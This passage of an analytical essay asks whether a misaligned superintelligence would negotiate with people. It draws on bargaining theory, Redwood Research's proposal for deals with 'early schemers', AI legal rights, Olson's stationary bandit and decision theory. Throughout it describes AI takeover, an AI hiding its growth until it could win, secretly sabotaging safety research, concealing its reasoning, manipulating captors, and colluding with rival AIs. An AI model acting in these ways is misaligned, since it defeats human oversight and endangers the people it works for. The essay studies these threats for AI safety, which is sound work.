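Here p₁ and p₂ are the stronger side's chances of winning now and later, c is the damage war does to the weaker side as a fraction of one year's stakes, and δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a unit next year relative to one now. With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.99, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, the left side is about 0.34 and the right side is 0.0005, so people would attack.

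Fearon stresses that the weaker side in this model fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back in the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war.

Powell finds that bargaining breaks down because of large, rapid shifts in power, and an AI that suddenly became far more capable would cause such a shift. If its power grew slowly, people might never find fighting clearly better than waiting. They would renegotiate every year and get a little less each time, ending up with the same 2 units out of 100. An AI that hid its growth until it had a 99% chance of winning would also avoid an early war, since people would have missed their chance to fight while it was weaker.

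The AI may want to buy something that would change the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland to help protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would later use the islands to put pressure on them, and a war followed that both countries would have preferred to avoid. People would have the same fear about an AI that offered a generous price for robot factories.

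Large advantages from striking first create another commitment problem, even if neither side's strength changes over time. Suppose the AI would win 80% of the time if it attacked first, and people would win 60% of the time if they did. With the same costs as before, the AI needs at least 80 − 15 = 65 units to accept peace, and people need at least 60 − 20 = 40. Together they need 105 units, but there are only 100 to divide, so no split satisfies both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a shootout but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of many future dealings does not help them, because killing the other ends those dealings. A company that can delete an AI in seconds, and an AI that can copy itself to computers beyond the company's reach, might be in this position. Fearon thinks the advantage of striking first has rarely been large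 enough among states to rule out every peaceful bargain.

A side that is growing stronger can sometimes solve the problem by giving up some of its strength. European powers that gained territory in the 18th and 19th centuries were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which made a preventive war against them less attractive. An AI might similarly let people keep control of something it depended on, or help them build a device that would destroy 40 units' worth of its equipment if it broke the agreement. An AI with a 99% chance of winning would then lose 41 units by fighting instead of 1, and people could demand up to 42 units. But the AI would have to be permanently unable to disarm the device, and people would have to be willing to use it. This is difficult to arrange with a superintelligence, which would be better than people at finding flaws in the design.

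### Paying AIs that could not win

The situation is different for an AI that has almost no chance of winning. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny and others at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes paying such AIs to cooperate. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers while appearing to help them. It counts as "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, either by itself or through a successor that shares its goals.

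The proposal begins with a story set in March 2028. A company uses an AI called CoCo-Q to do all its software engineering. CoCo-Q is misaligned but knows that it can't overpower the company, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research without anyone noticing. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over. With a deal, CoCo-Q might have revealed its misalignment in time for the company to hold CoCo-R back.

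CoCo-Q could offer to stop its sabotage, point out security holes, share research ideas and show how it had been hiding its reasoning. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees had to represent the AI's interests. The AI could have the money spent on anything legal that did not endanger people, such as a charity it favoured or computing time to work out what it wanted. Most of the payment would stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

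CoCo-Q has poor alternatives. It could hope that its successor will have the same goals, but the company could make this less likely by changing how it trains the new model. It could sabotage safety work and hope that the successor will reward it, but the two cannot agree on anything before the successor exists. Or it could try to shape the successor's goals in secret, but it would probably find this even harder than the company did, and the company failed to give CoCo-Q the goals it wanted even while working openly.

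How much people would have to promise an AI depends on its chance of winning and how much it trusts them to pay. Suppose an AI wants as much as possible of 100 units and has a 1% chance of seizing them all, so refusing a deal is worth 1 unit to it. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that people will pay, they have to promise it more than 4 units. An AI with a 60% chance of winning and the same doubts would need a promise of more than 240 units, when only 100 exist. Even if it trusted people completely, it would want more than 60. *Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, a co-author's summary, says that AIs powerful enough to take over probably won't want this kind of deal.

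Some AIs would be satisfied with much less. One might care only about its own wellbeing, or want only a fixed number of paperclips. A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* on LessWrong thinks the possibility of such limited wants makes the case for offering deals extremely strong.

### How each side could trust the other

Redwood Research considers trust the main difficulty. AI systems are not legal persons and cannot sue a company that refuses to pay them, so the proposal includes a foundation. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. Another post, Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, explains that AIs have difficulty judging whether people are telling the truth because people have so much control over them. A company could fabricate an entire negotiation to see what its model would confess. Researchers already tell models false things to test them,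 and models may learn this from their training data.

One remedy would be for companies to promise never to lie to a model when its instructions contain a marker that only the company can produce. Companies could also set aside the money in advance, and pay at once when a model delivers something they can check immediately. *Making deals with early schemers* describes people's record of deals with AI systems so far as positive and recommends building on it. It suggests testing whether a deal would change the behaviour of current models that researchers have made to underperform on purpose. It insists that the researchers pay what they promise.

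People have as much reason to doubt the AI. They can check a security hole it reports, but they may not be able to tell whether it has stopped sabotaging research. Redwood Research proposes storing records of what the AI did so that better tools could examine them years later. This would work only if the AI were willing to wait that long to be paid. A later paper, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, because these deals do not depend on people's long-term promises.

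There are other practical objections:

- An AI that admits to scheming gives away its secret at once, and by default it forgets the conversation afterwards, while the company does not. The company could use the confession to retrain it and pay nothing.
- A confession may not persuade anyone who doubts that AIs scheme. The reader on LessWrong suggests paying something for a bare confession and more for convincing evidence.
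- A model that had read about such deals might claim to be a schemer when it wasn't. Redwood Research's most obvious answer is to pay only AIs that really were scheming and were able to help.
- The AI has to remember the deal and stick to it in millions of separate conversations. The company could train it on documents about the agreement, but nobody knows how reliably this would work.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the more basic doubt that deals with AI are hard to discuss without treating it as human, because making a deal ordinarily means thinking of the other party as a creature that wants things. But the proposal only requires an AI that responds when people make its goal easier to reach, not one with feelings. A model that pursued different goals in different conversations would be a poor partner, whether or not it was conscious.

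Even a successful deal with CoCo-Q would not bind CoCo-R, the more capable model, which would have made no promise and might have entirely different goals. The deal would give people a warning and some help before CoCo-R arrived, but they would still have to act on the warning.

### Contracts, property and lawsuits for AI

Companies could make such deals one at a time, but a legal system could make them routine. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. Corporations, which are also non-human agents with their own goals, already have these rights.

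Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, first describe what they expect under present law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. An owner whose AI shares only some of the owner's goals will want to replace it with one that shares more, and the police will back the owner if the AI resists. The owner benefits from shutting the AI down, while everyone else shares the risk that it will fight back. Threatening to punish the AI for fighting would not deter it, because it already expects people to delete it.

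In their model, each side can attack or leave the other alone, with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, and that they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

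In one version of the model, giving the AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed works. People exploit the AI but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting. They keep 3,500, which is more than they would get by leaving it alone. But this depends on there being 5,000 to share. If an attacker could gain only 3,999, no division would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. The AI would also doubt that the right would last, since every improvement in its treatment would leave people with less and tempt them to repeal the right.

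Both sides gain from a contract. A company might give an AI computing time to use for its own goals, and the AI might supply a cure for a cancer. Courts make such exchanges possible by assuring each side that it can deliver first and still get what it is owed. No court could enforce an agreement not to destroy the other side, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people and AIs would instead make billions of small contracts, and that the wealth these created would be worth more to each side than anything it could seize.

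Suppose trade raises the value of peace for each side from 3,000 to 10,000 (an invented figure). An AI that expects people to be peaceful now prefers peace, worth 10,000, to attacking, worth 5,000. But if it expects them to attack, it still prefers to attack and get 1,000 rather than stay peaceful and get nothing. The same is true of people. Peace and war are now both stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would itself help by signaling that people intend to cooperate. Barnett (2024) recommended an early version of their article in his post *AI Rights for Human Safety* and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts.

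If AIs no longer wanted anything that people could make or do, trade would add little to the value of peace, and the original game would return. Salib and Goldstein argue that people's comparative advantage could last a long time, but they accept that the rights would do little good once it ended.

The other main objection is that property makes its owner stronger. An AI could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or research into improving itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that the AI's choice depends on whether an attack would be worth more to it than continued trade, not on whether the attack would succeed. This is partly right, but wealth affects that comparison too. If an AI's earnings raised its chance of winning from 60% to 99% and reduced what it would lose by fighting, the value of an attack would rise along with the value of trade. People who foresaw this would have the same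 reason to strike early as in the four-year example.

For that reason, they would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. Privacy would let an AI develop new abilities in secret and make its strength harder to judge. They also suggest that AIs should lose their contracts and property if they used their wealth to become more dangerous. This penalty could deter only an AI that the courts and police could still overpower, because someone would have to be able to seize the property.

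Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. They count some systems well beyond human ability as moderately powerful. They write that an arbitrarily powerful AI would lack two reasons to cooperate, since it would lose very little by attacking and gain few benefits from small-scale trade.

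## Whether a ruler of humanity would take everything or only a share

An AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing would have little reason to negotiate a settlement, but it would still have to decide how much to take. If it took everything people had, they might stop producing, leaving little to take the next year. Thompson builds much of his model on this point, which economists had already applied to human rulers.

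In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also suppressed bandits and defeated White Wolf's large roving band. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why. A roving bandit takes all he can, because he gains nothing from what he leaves behind, and people who expect such raids have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He collects more over time by taking a regular share, because people then keep producing. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

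Such a ruler still takes as much as he can get. Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 20% then brings in 16 units, 50% brings in 25, and 80% brings in 16, so the ruler chooses 50%. Since he gets half of anything extra his subjects make, he will also pay for roads or police as long as each unit he spends raises their output by at least two units.

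### Thompson's four cases

Thompson puts his zinc-seeking AI in four situations and describes each as worse for people than the one before.

| People's position | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does | Does the patient AI negotiate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can afford to punish theft | Buys zinc | Buys zinc | Yes |
| They can't punish theft, but can move to a rival AI | Takes a share | Takes everything, and people leave | No |
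| They can neither punish theft nor leave | Takes a share | Takes everything | No |
| They face an AI that has only one chance to take | Pays in advance | Ignores them | Yes |

People who can punish the AI might fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. If the AI expects this, it buys zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson accepts that some thefts would be too small to be worth punishing, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

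A stronger AI could evade or undo any punishment. Thompson then supposes several equally strong AIs, each able to steal only in its own area. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their mining to a rival's area and never bring it back. The rival might take less, for example because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. The local AI can keep people from leaving by skimming, which means taking little enough that they prefer to stay.

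People may have nowhere to go, either because one AI is far stronger than the rest or because the AIs work together. Thompson's AI then becomes Olson's stationary bandit. If it took everything people had, they would have less reason to mine, so its income would still fall. It can avoid this by taxing them instead.

### How patient the ruler has to be

The AI's calculation is the same whether people would respond to a total seizure by moving away or by working less. It depends on four quantities:

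- S is what the AI gets in a period when it takes everything.
- T is what it gets in each period if it only ever takes a share.
- s is what it gets in each later period once it has taken everything.
- δ, as before, is the value to the AI of a unit next period relative to a unit now.

1. Taking a share forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ).
2. Taking everything brings S now and s in every later period, which is worth S + δs/(1 − δ).
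3. Taking a share is at least as good if T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s).
5. Rearranging gives δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up now by taking only a share, and the denominator is how far its income would fall after it took everything. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the fraction is 4/8, so the AI takes a share if it values income in the next period at least half as much as income now. At δ = 0.9, taking a share would be worth 60 units, compared with 28 for taking everything.

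Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient. It could keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence would lie in the future. But even a ruler who cares about the future may not expect to be in power then. Olson points out that a ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. Suppose an AI cared equally about every period but had a 60% chance each period of permanently losing control of people. It should then value the next period's income at 0.4 of this one's, and with the figures above it would take everything. People who kept trying to regain control might make the AI more likely to do so.

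In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson's ruler behaves much like a profit-maximising business, and names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not behave that way. An AI that consistently maximised paperclips would fit Olson's model better than Stalin did, but it would care about people's output only as long as nothing else gave it more paperclips.

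### Why taxation is not trade

In the two cases where the AI skims from people or taxes them, they never agree to anything. Thompson writes of the taxing AI, "The ASI never trades." His summary of the paper could still suggest that people would bargain with the AI throughout, and he writes of a "market for theft" between rival AIs. The two cases are evidence against the prediction that a misaligned superintelligence would take everything or kill everyone, but not against the claim that it would never negotiate. Thompson also accepts that slavery fits his model, since a patient owner would give slaves food, healthcare and education if that made them productive enough.

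He has the AI tax people because he assumes that taking a share always brings it more than paying them. A tax costs the AI nothing, but people who pay high taxes produce less. In the earlier example, the best possible tax brought in 25 units. If people would willingly produce 80 units in exchange for a medicine that cost the AI 10, the exchange would leave it with 70. An AI that could take anything might therefore still prefer to pay. It could also reward people for work they weren't allowed to refuse, which would not be negotiation.

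Thompson suggests that the AI might commit to limits on what it takes, such as a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people would then produce more. Olson doubts such promises. No judge can overrule an absolute ruler, so his subjects can never fully believe him. Olson says there has never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

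### Paying for zinc that nobody has mined yet

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take zinc and gains nothing from what people produce afterwards. It would take all of any large stock, so people mine only as much as they need themselves. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay them now for zinc they will mine later.

Let E be the AI's gain from the trade when it gets the zinc, and let I be what it earns by ignoring people and doing something else. Let β (beta) be the value today of a unit received on the delivery date, relative to a unit received now. The trade is worth βE to the AI today, so it pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or equivalently β ≥ I/E. With I = 3 and E = 5, the threshold is 0.6. A less patient AI, with β below 0.6, would ignore people, who would have just enough to live on.

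In this case the AI negotiates, because people can refuse and it will then ignore them. The danger of theft still weakens their bargaining position by keeping them poor. Thompson considers this case the bleakest, yet he ranks this trade as the best possible result for people. The case can therefore end better for them than the previous one, in which a permanent ruler takes part of their output every year.

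Thompson takes the idea from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which used the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in west central Africa in the second half of the 19th century. Caravans, often of 70 or 80 people, went inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast, so robbing a village was often cheaper than trading with it. Villagers responded by keeping little in store, leaving the rubber in the forest and the tusks on the elephants until a trader had paid. One traveller reported that traders then had to wait months or years for the goods. The debt also gave traders a reason to keep the villagers who owed them alive and to protect them from other caravans.

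This did not work for people or cattle, which villagers could not leave uncollected in the forest, so caravans that wanted slaves had more to gain from a raid. Leeson finds few mentions of credit in the first half of the century and many later, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important than slaves. This supports his explanation, but his sources are mainly from the later period, which may account for part of the difference.

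People dealing with an AI could likewise withhold only the products of work they had not yet done. They couldn't withhold their land, the zinc in the ground or their own bodies, and an AI with digging machines could take the zinc without waiting for them. Caravan traders also couldn't come back and seize what they had paid, because they paid with things like alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which villagers soon used up. A superintelligence that paid in money or computing power might be able to take its payment back.

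The AI also has to trust people to deliver. Thompson concludes that they always would, because otherwise the AI would seize what little they had. But he leaves out the work they would save by breaking their promise. If mining the zinc took effort worth 8 units to them and the AI could seize only 2 units of goods, they would do better not to mine it. The AI would foresee this and refuse to pay in advance, unless it could punish them more severely. One African trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who had failed to pay him a debt.

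### When machines can replace the taxpayers

Because the taxing AI in the example depended on people's work, its income fell to 2 after it took everything. If it could use machines instead, its income would fall less, and it would prefer taxing people only if it were more patient. In the table, S stays at 10 and T at 6.

| s, income per period after taking everything | Lowest δ at which taking a share is as good |
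|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 7 | None |

If the AI could earn 7 a period from what it had seized, it would get 10 instead of 6 now and 7 instead of 6 in every later period, so taking everything would be better however patient it was. This could be true even if machines produced less than people. Suppose the people around a mine produce 12 units a period and the AI takes 6, leaving them enough to live on and a reason to work. If machines on the same land produced only 9 units and used 2 of those to run, the AI would get 7. Olson similarly argues that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to justify guarding them.

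Great patience can even make things worse for people. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI earned only 2 a period for five periods while it built machines, and 7 a period from then on. It would tax people if its δ were between about 0.51 and 0.94. With a lower δ, it would take everything to get the 10 units now, and with a higher one, it would do so for the machines' later income. An AI as patient as Thompson expects might well be above the range. It might do even better by taxing people while it built the machines and then replacing the people.

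Thompson replies that people would keep their comparative advantage in simple work such as mining, because the AI would have better uses for its computing power. This gives the AI a good reason to keep people working while computing power and robots are scarce, but does not guarantee that s stays below T.

Thompson thinks the worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. If machines could bring the AI more than people's taxes do, the first condition alone would be enough, because people could not deter it by threatening to leave or stop working.

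He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might offer it something in return for stopping, and he argues that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to make a deal. But a deal would require them to have something the AI wanted and could not simply take.

### Whether rival AIs would compete or collude

Competition between AIs would help people only if each AI controlled its own area, as Thompson assumes, and people could move between areas. If several AIs could raid the same mine, each would have a reason to take everything before the others did, like Olson's roving bandits. Even if people could move, they couldn't take resources such as zinc deposits with them.

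The AIs might agree to take the same large share everywhere, so that nobody would gain by leaving. Thompson mentions collusion as one way people could lose their chance to flee, but does not model it. The patience that would make an AI take only a share could also help it collude. Suppose two AIs each collect 6 a period under such an agreement. One could break it by offering people better terms, which would attract the other's people and bring the cheating AI 10 in the first period. The other would then make a similar offer, and competition would reduce both to 2 a period. These are the same figures as before, so each AI keeps the agreement if its δ is 0.5 or more. Cheating would be hard to hide, because the other AI would notice its own people leaving.

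Rivals might restrain a paperclip maximiser for their own sake. According to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), other agents would gain more and more from stopping the maximiser as its factories threatened their environment. The paper proposes a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves market mechanism, in which everyone reports how much they value each outcome, the outcome with the highest total wins, and participants pay for the losses they impose on others. Eventually, stopping the factories would have the highest total. But the maximiser would have to obey the result, so the other agents would need to be strong enough to punish it, much as the government does in Thompson's first case. Their intervention would protect people only if people's losses counted in the total, or if the other agents happened to want what people want.

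### An AI that could not control its own creations

An AI might also decide not to acquire the power to rule. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) begins with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything in the process. An AI that was stronger than every human and always had a use for more resources would take everything. But a newly made paperclip AI isn't that strong, so it would first have to become so.

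Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to become more powerful it needs one that specialises in gaining power. His argument then has four steps:

1. The specialist wants power rather than paperclips.
2. Once it is stronger than the paperclip AI, it can take that AI's resources and use them to gain more power.
3. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, whereas it can make some if it leaves the specialist off.
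4. A paperclip AI that foresees this never switches the specialist on.

The paperclip AI would still switch on research AIs to find better ways to make paperclips, because they would not be strong enough to rob it. By the same reasoning, a research AI would not switch on an AI that specializes in power either. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI could get resources only through voluntary trade. It would therefore have to negotiate, unlike Thompson's AI when it skims or taxes.

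Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized. He answers that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep gathering power in case it needed more. He leaves open a second objection, that an AI might be able to improve itself and keep its original goals without creating a separate agent. It would then face no threat from a specialist and might take everything. Thompson assumes an AI strong enough to control any agents it creates.

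Gans's argument also requires the paperclip AI to be almost certain that it would lose control of any specialist it switched on. Suppose it could make 5 units of paperclips by trading, or 100 if a specialist seized everything for it. If it had more than a 5% chance of keeping control, it would make more on average by switching the specialist on, so an AI that owned very little might take the risk. A more capable AI would probably also be better at creating specialists that shared its goals. The argument is therefore most reassuring about an AI that can foresee the control problem but can't solve it.

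## Whether a perfectly rational agent would cooperate anyway

In every case so far, the AI held back from taking what it wanted because it expected too great a loss from a fine, a war, a fall in next year's output or a rival it could not control. Some people think cooperation is part of being fully rational, so a maximal agent would deal fairly with people even when it could rob them without losing anything. If they are right, premise 5 of the argument for an AI that never negotiates is false, because the agent's own reasoning would hold it back.

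### Cooperating with a copy

This hope comes partly from work on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and never meet again. Suppose two AIs have each promised to send the other a shipment of zinc. The figures, which are invented, show how many paperclips, in millions, each AI could then make.

| | Second AI sends its zinc | Second AI keeps its zinc |
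|---|---|---|
| **First AI sends its zinc** | 7 each | First 0, second 10 |
| **First AI keeps its zinc** | First 10, second 0 | 3 each |

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action with the best effects. The first AI's choice has no effect on the second's. Keeping the zinc brings the first AI 3 million more paperclips whatever the second does, so it keeps the zinc. If the second AI reasons the same way, each makes 3 million paperclips, when each could have made 7 million by cooperating.

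Now suppose the second AI is an exact copy of the first, with the same information. Both will reason the same way and make the same choice, so they get 7 each if they send their zinc and 3 each if they keep it. Evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, recommends sending the zinc. So does functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An agent that follows it considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced each choice, and the copy uses the same procedure.

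The match doesn't have to be perfect. Let q be the chance that the other AI makes the same choice, whichever choice that is.

1. Sending the zinc is worth 7q.
2. Keeping it is worth 3q + 10(1 − q), which equals 10 − 7q.
3. Sending is better if 14q > 10, so q must be more than about 71%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. They often test it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends taking both, even when you can see inside them, because that always brings $1,000 more than taking one. He grants that people who take one box usually leave with $1 million and those who take both with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well an agent who follows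 it does, so they consider taking one box rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps their recommendations but explains them as cooperation with one's past self, who would have wanted to commit to taking one box.

This dispute may not matter much for a maximal agent. If the most capable agent is the one that ends up with the most, it will find some way to cooperate with its copies, perhaps by committing to do so before it meets them. This doesn't show that it would cooperate with people, who are not its copies.

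### Why the same reasoning may not protect people

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that a perfectly rational agent cooperates only where cooperation gets it more of what it wants. He imagines the agent playing against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The agent's decision has no effect on the rock, so the agent defects and gets 10 million paperclips instead of 7 million.

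Even a weak link between an agent's choice and a prediction of it can be enough to change which choice is best. If Newcomb's predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000(1 − p) + $1,000. Taking one box is better when p is above 50.05%. But if someone filled the boxes without trying to predict the choice, the agent would take both.

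To see whether people are more like the predictor or the rock, suppose they have locked a paperclip maker in a computer and offer to release it if it will later give them half the universe.

1. They study its code and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise. A 50% chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of it, which seems better than what they could expect from the next AI, so they release it.
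2. An AI that planned to betray them would have looked the same to them, and they would have released it too.
3. Breaking the promise therefore doesn't make release any less likely, and it doubles the number of paperclips. The AI breaks it.

The deal works only if people can tell which AIs would keep their word. An honest AI would have a reason to make its thinking easy to check, but Soares argues that any AI would have an even stronger reason to seem easy to check while hiding something. He also argues that people who could verify such a promise would have no need to bargain for half the universe. They could leave the AI switched off unless it would design a second AI that they could verify would serve them, in return for 0.1% of the universe. In practice, he expects the paperclip maker to manipulate its captors long before any of this, or the organisation holding it to release it because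 competitors are close behind.

A perfectly rational AI could also do better by cooperating with a rival AI than with people. A commenter on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* imagines that people offer half the universe to a locked-up AI that wants paperclips, while another laboratory will soon release an AI that wants staples. The first AI could refuse and stay locked up, expecting the second to fill three-quarters of the universe with paperclips and the rest with staples, leaving people with nothing. Both AIs would gain, because if the first accepted the offer, it would get only half and the second would get nothing. Each would have to predict the other accurately without talking to it, which two superintelligences might be able to do.

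The same commenter thinks people could still get a little if they understood the AI completely and nobody could manipulate them. They could offer it a head start of perhaps six months over its competitor, and in return it might leave them a few galaxies.

### Small shares and distant partners

Another commenter accepts that decision theory won't win people a share as large as half the universe, but thinks Soares fails to show that an AI wouldn't use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. Soares had considered an even smaller share, a single star system, which is about 10^−24 of the resources within reach. He thinks the AI could become so sure its captors had been guessing that it wouldn't give up even that much. Its chance of being wrong would be about the same as the chance of correctly calling 80 coin tosses in a row. Soares offers this as a guess,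 and it depends on how much the AI could learn about people's reasoning from observing them or scanning their brains.

Other proposals involve trading with partners outside our world. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and in some of them people may build an AI that shares their values. One commenter suggests that the survivors in those branches could make paperclips if paperclip-making AIs in other branches spared people. Soares replies that the survivors would gain nothing by trading half of their universe for half of someone else's. They also wouldn't know whether to make paperclips or giant gold obelisks, since different branches would produce AIs with different goals. He thinks people might at most get an asteroid in many of the branches.

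Another reply in the discussion makes the trade look more attractive. The commenter would prefer a guaranteed future for 100 million people, including loved ones, to a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of anything at all. For someone with that preference, giving up survivors' resources to save people in other branches is like buying insurance. But the trade requires a reliable way to predict what the AI will do in a branch nobody can visit.

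Aliens might also reward an AI for treating weaker creatures well. Suppose 10% of those the AI will meet are as helpless as the rock, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that cooperate with everyone, including rocks. With the zinc figures, cooperating with everyone brings 7 each time. Exploiting the helpless brings 10 from them and 3 from everyone else, an average of 3.7, so the AI would treat the helpless well. Soares doubts that the universe contains many such enforcers, or that they could offer more than the AI would gain by betraying people. If they existed and offered enough, the AI would be dealing with them, and people would have no say in the terms.

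One participant hopes that a fully rational agent might follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew which agent it was. Since it might have turned out to be a human, it would have chosen a policy that treated humans decently. The participant warns that this idea could be crazy. It also goes much further than cooperating with a copy, which gets a paperclip maker more of the paperclips it already wants. An AI that knows it wants paperclips would expect fewer of them if it chose as though it didn't know this, and nobody in the discussion explains why rationality would require that.

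### Whether intelligence includes knowing what to want

A superintelligence might give up its paperclip goal. An agent that reasons better than people about everything should also reason better about ethics, and it might conclude that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. If it is right, intelligence alone does not guarantee cooperation. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at finding means to an end. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as the goal of being stupid. The thesis is only about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if hostile AI were likely.

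Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the thesis cannot do the job that the argument for existential risk gives it. They reconstruct that argument from two claims:

- **Control:** superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- **Goals:** any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept both claims, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control relies on general intelligence, the full range of human abilities at a higher level. The claim about goals relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between the two claims.

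They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the claim about goals. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it, so a superintelligence with every human ability should be able to do the same.

If intelligence is taken to be instrumental, Müller and Cannon doubt the claim about control. Go programs already beat every human and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it can think about electricity, money and people. But if an AI can work out that it won't win after someone turns it off, Müller and Cannon ask, why couldn't it also realise that some things matter more than winning? They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

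Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could have both thoughts. An agent can consider a claim without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, although it can understand the idea. Similarly, a Go-playing AI could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If it takes "bad" to mean "leading to fewer wins", it will conclude that killing everyone is not bad in itself.

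He also explains why reflection would rarely change the AI's goal. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and that standard is still the number of paperclips. It doesn't switch because switching would usually lead to fewer of them.

However, an agent may agree to change its goal, depending on how it makes decisions. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker does so, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that the example works for causal and evidential decision theory but apparently not for functional decision theory, which is partly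 meant to protect agents from blackmail.

A careful version of the risk argument does not equivocate, because it can mean general intelligence throughout and grant that the AI would discuss ethics better than any philosopher. It must then also claim that good ethical reasoning would not make the AI change its goal. Müller and Cannon are right that this claim needs a defence, and Häggström supplies one for an AI with a single clear goal. People's ability to revise their goals is weak evidence against him. Someone who gives up counting sand usually does so for something else they care about, such as friends or health, while a pure paperclip maker cares only about paperclips.

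An AI that came out of training with many conflicting goals would be more like a person in this respect. Reflection might change what it wanted, but the change would help people only if some of its goals favoured them.

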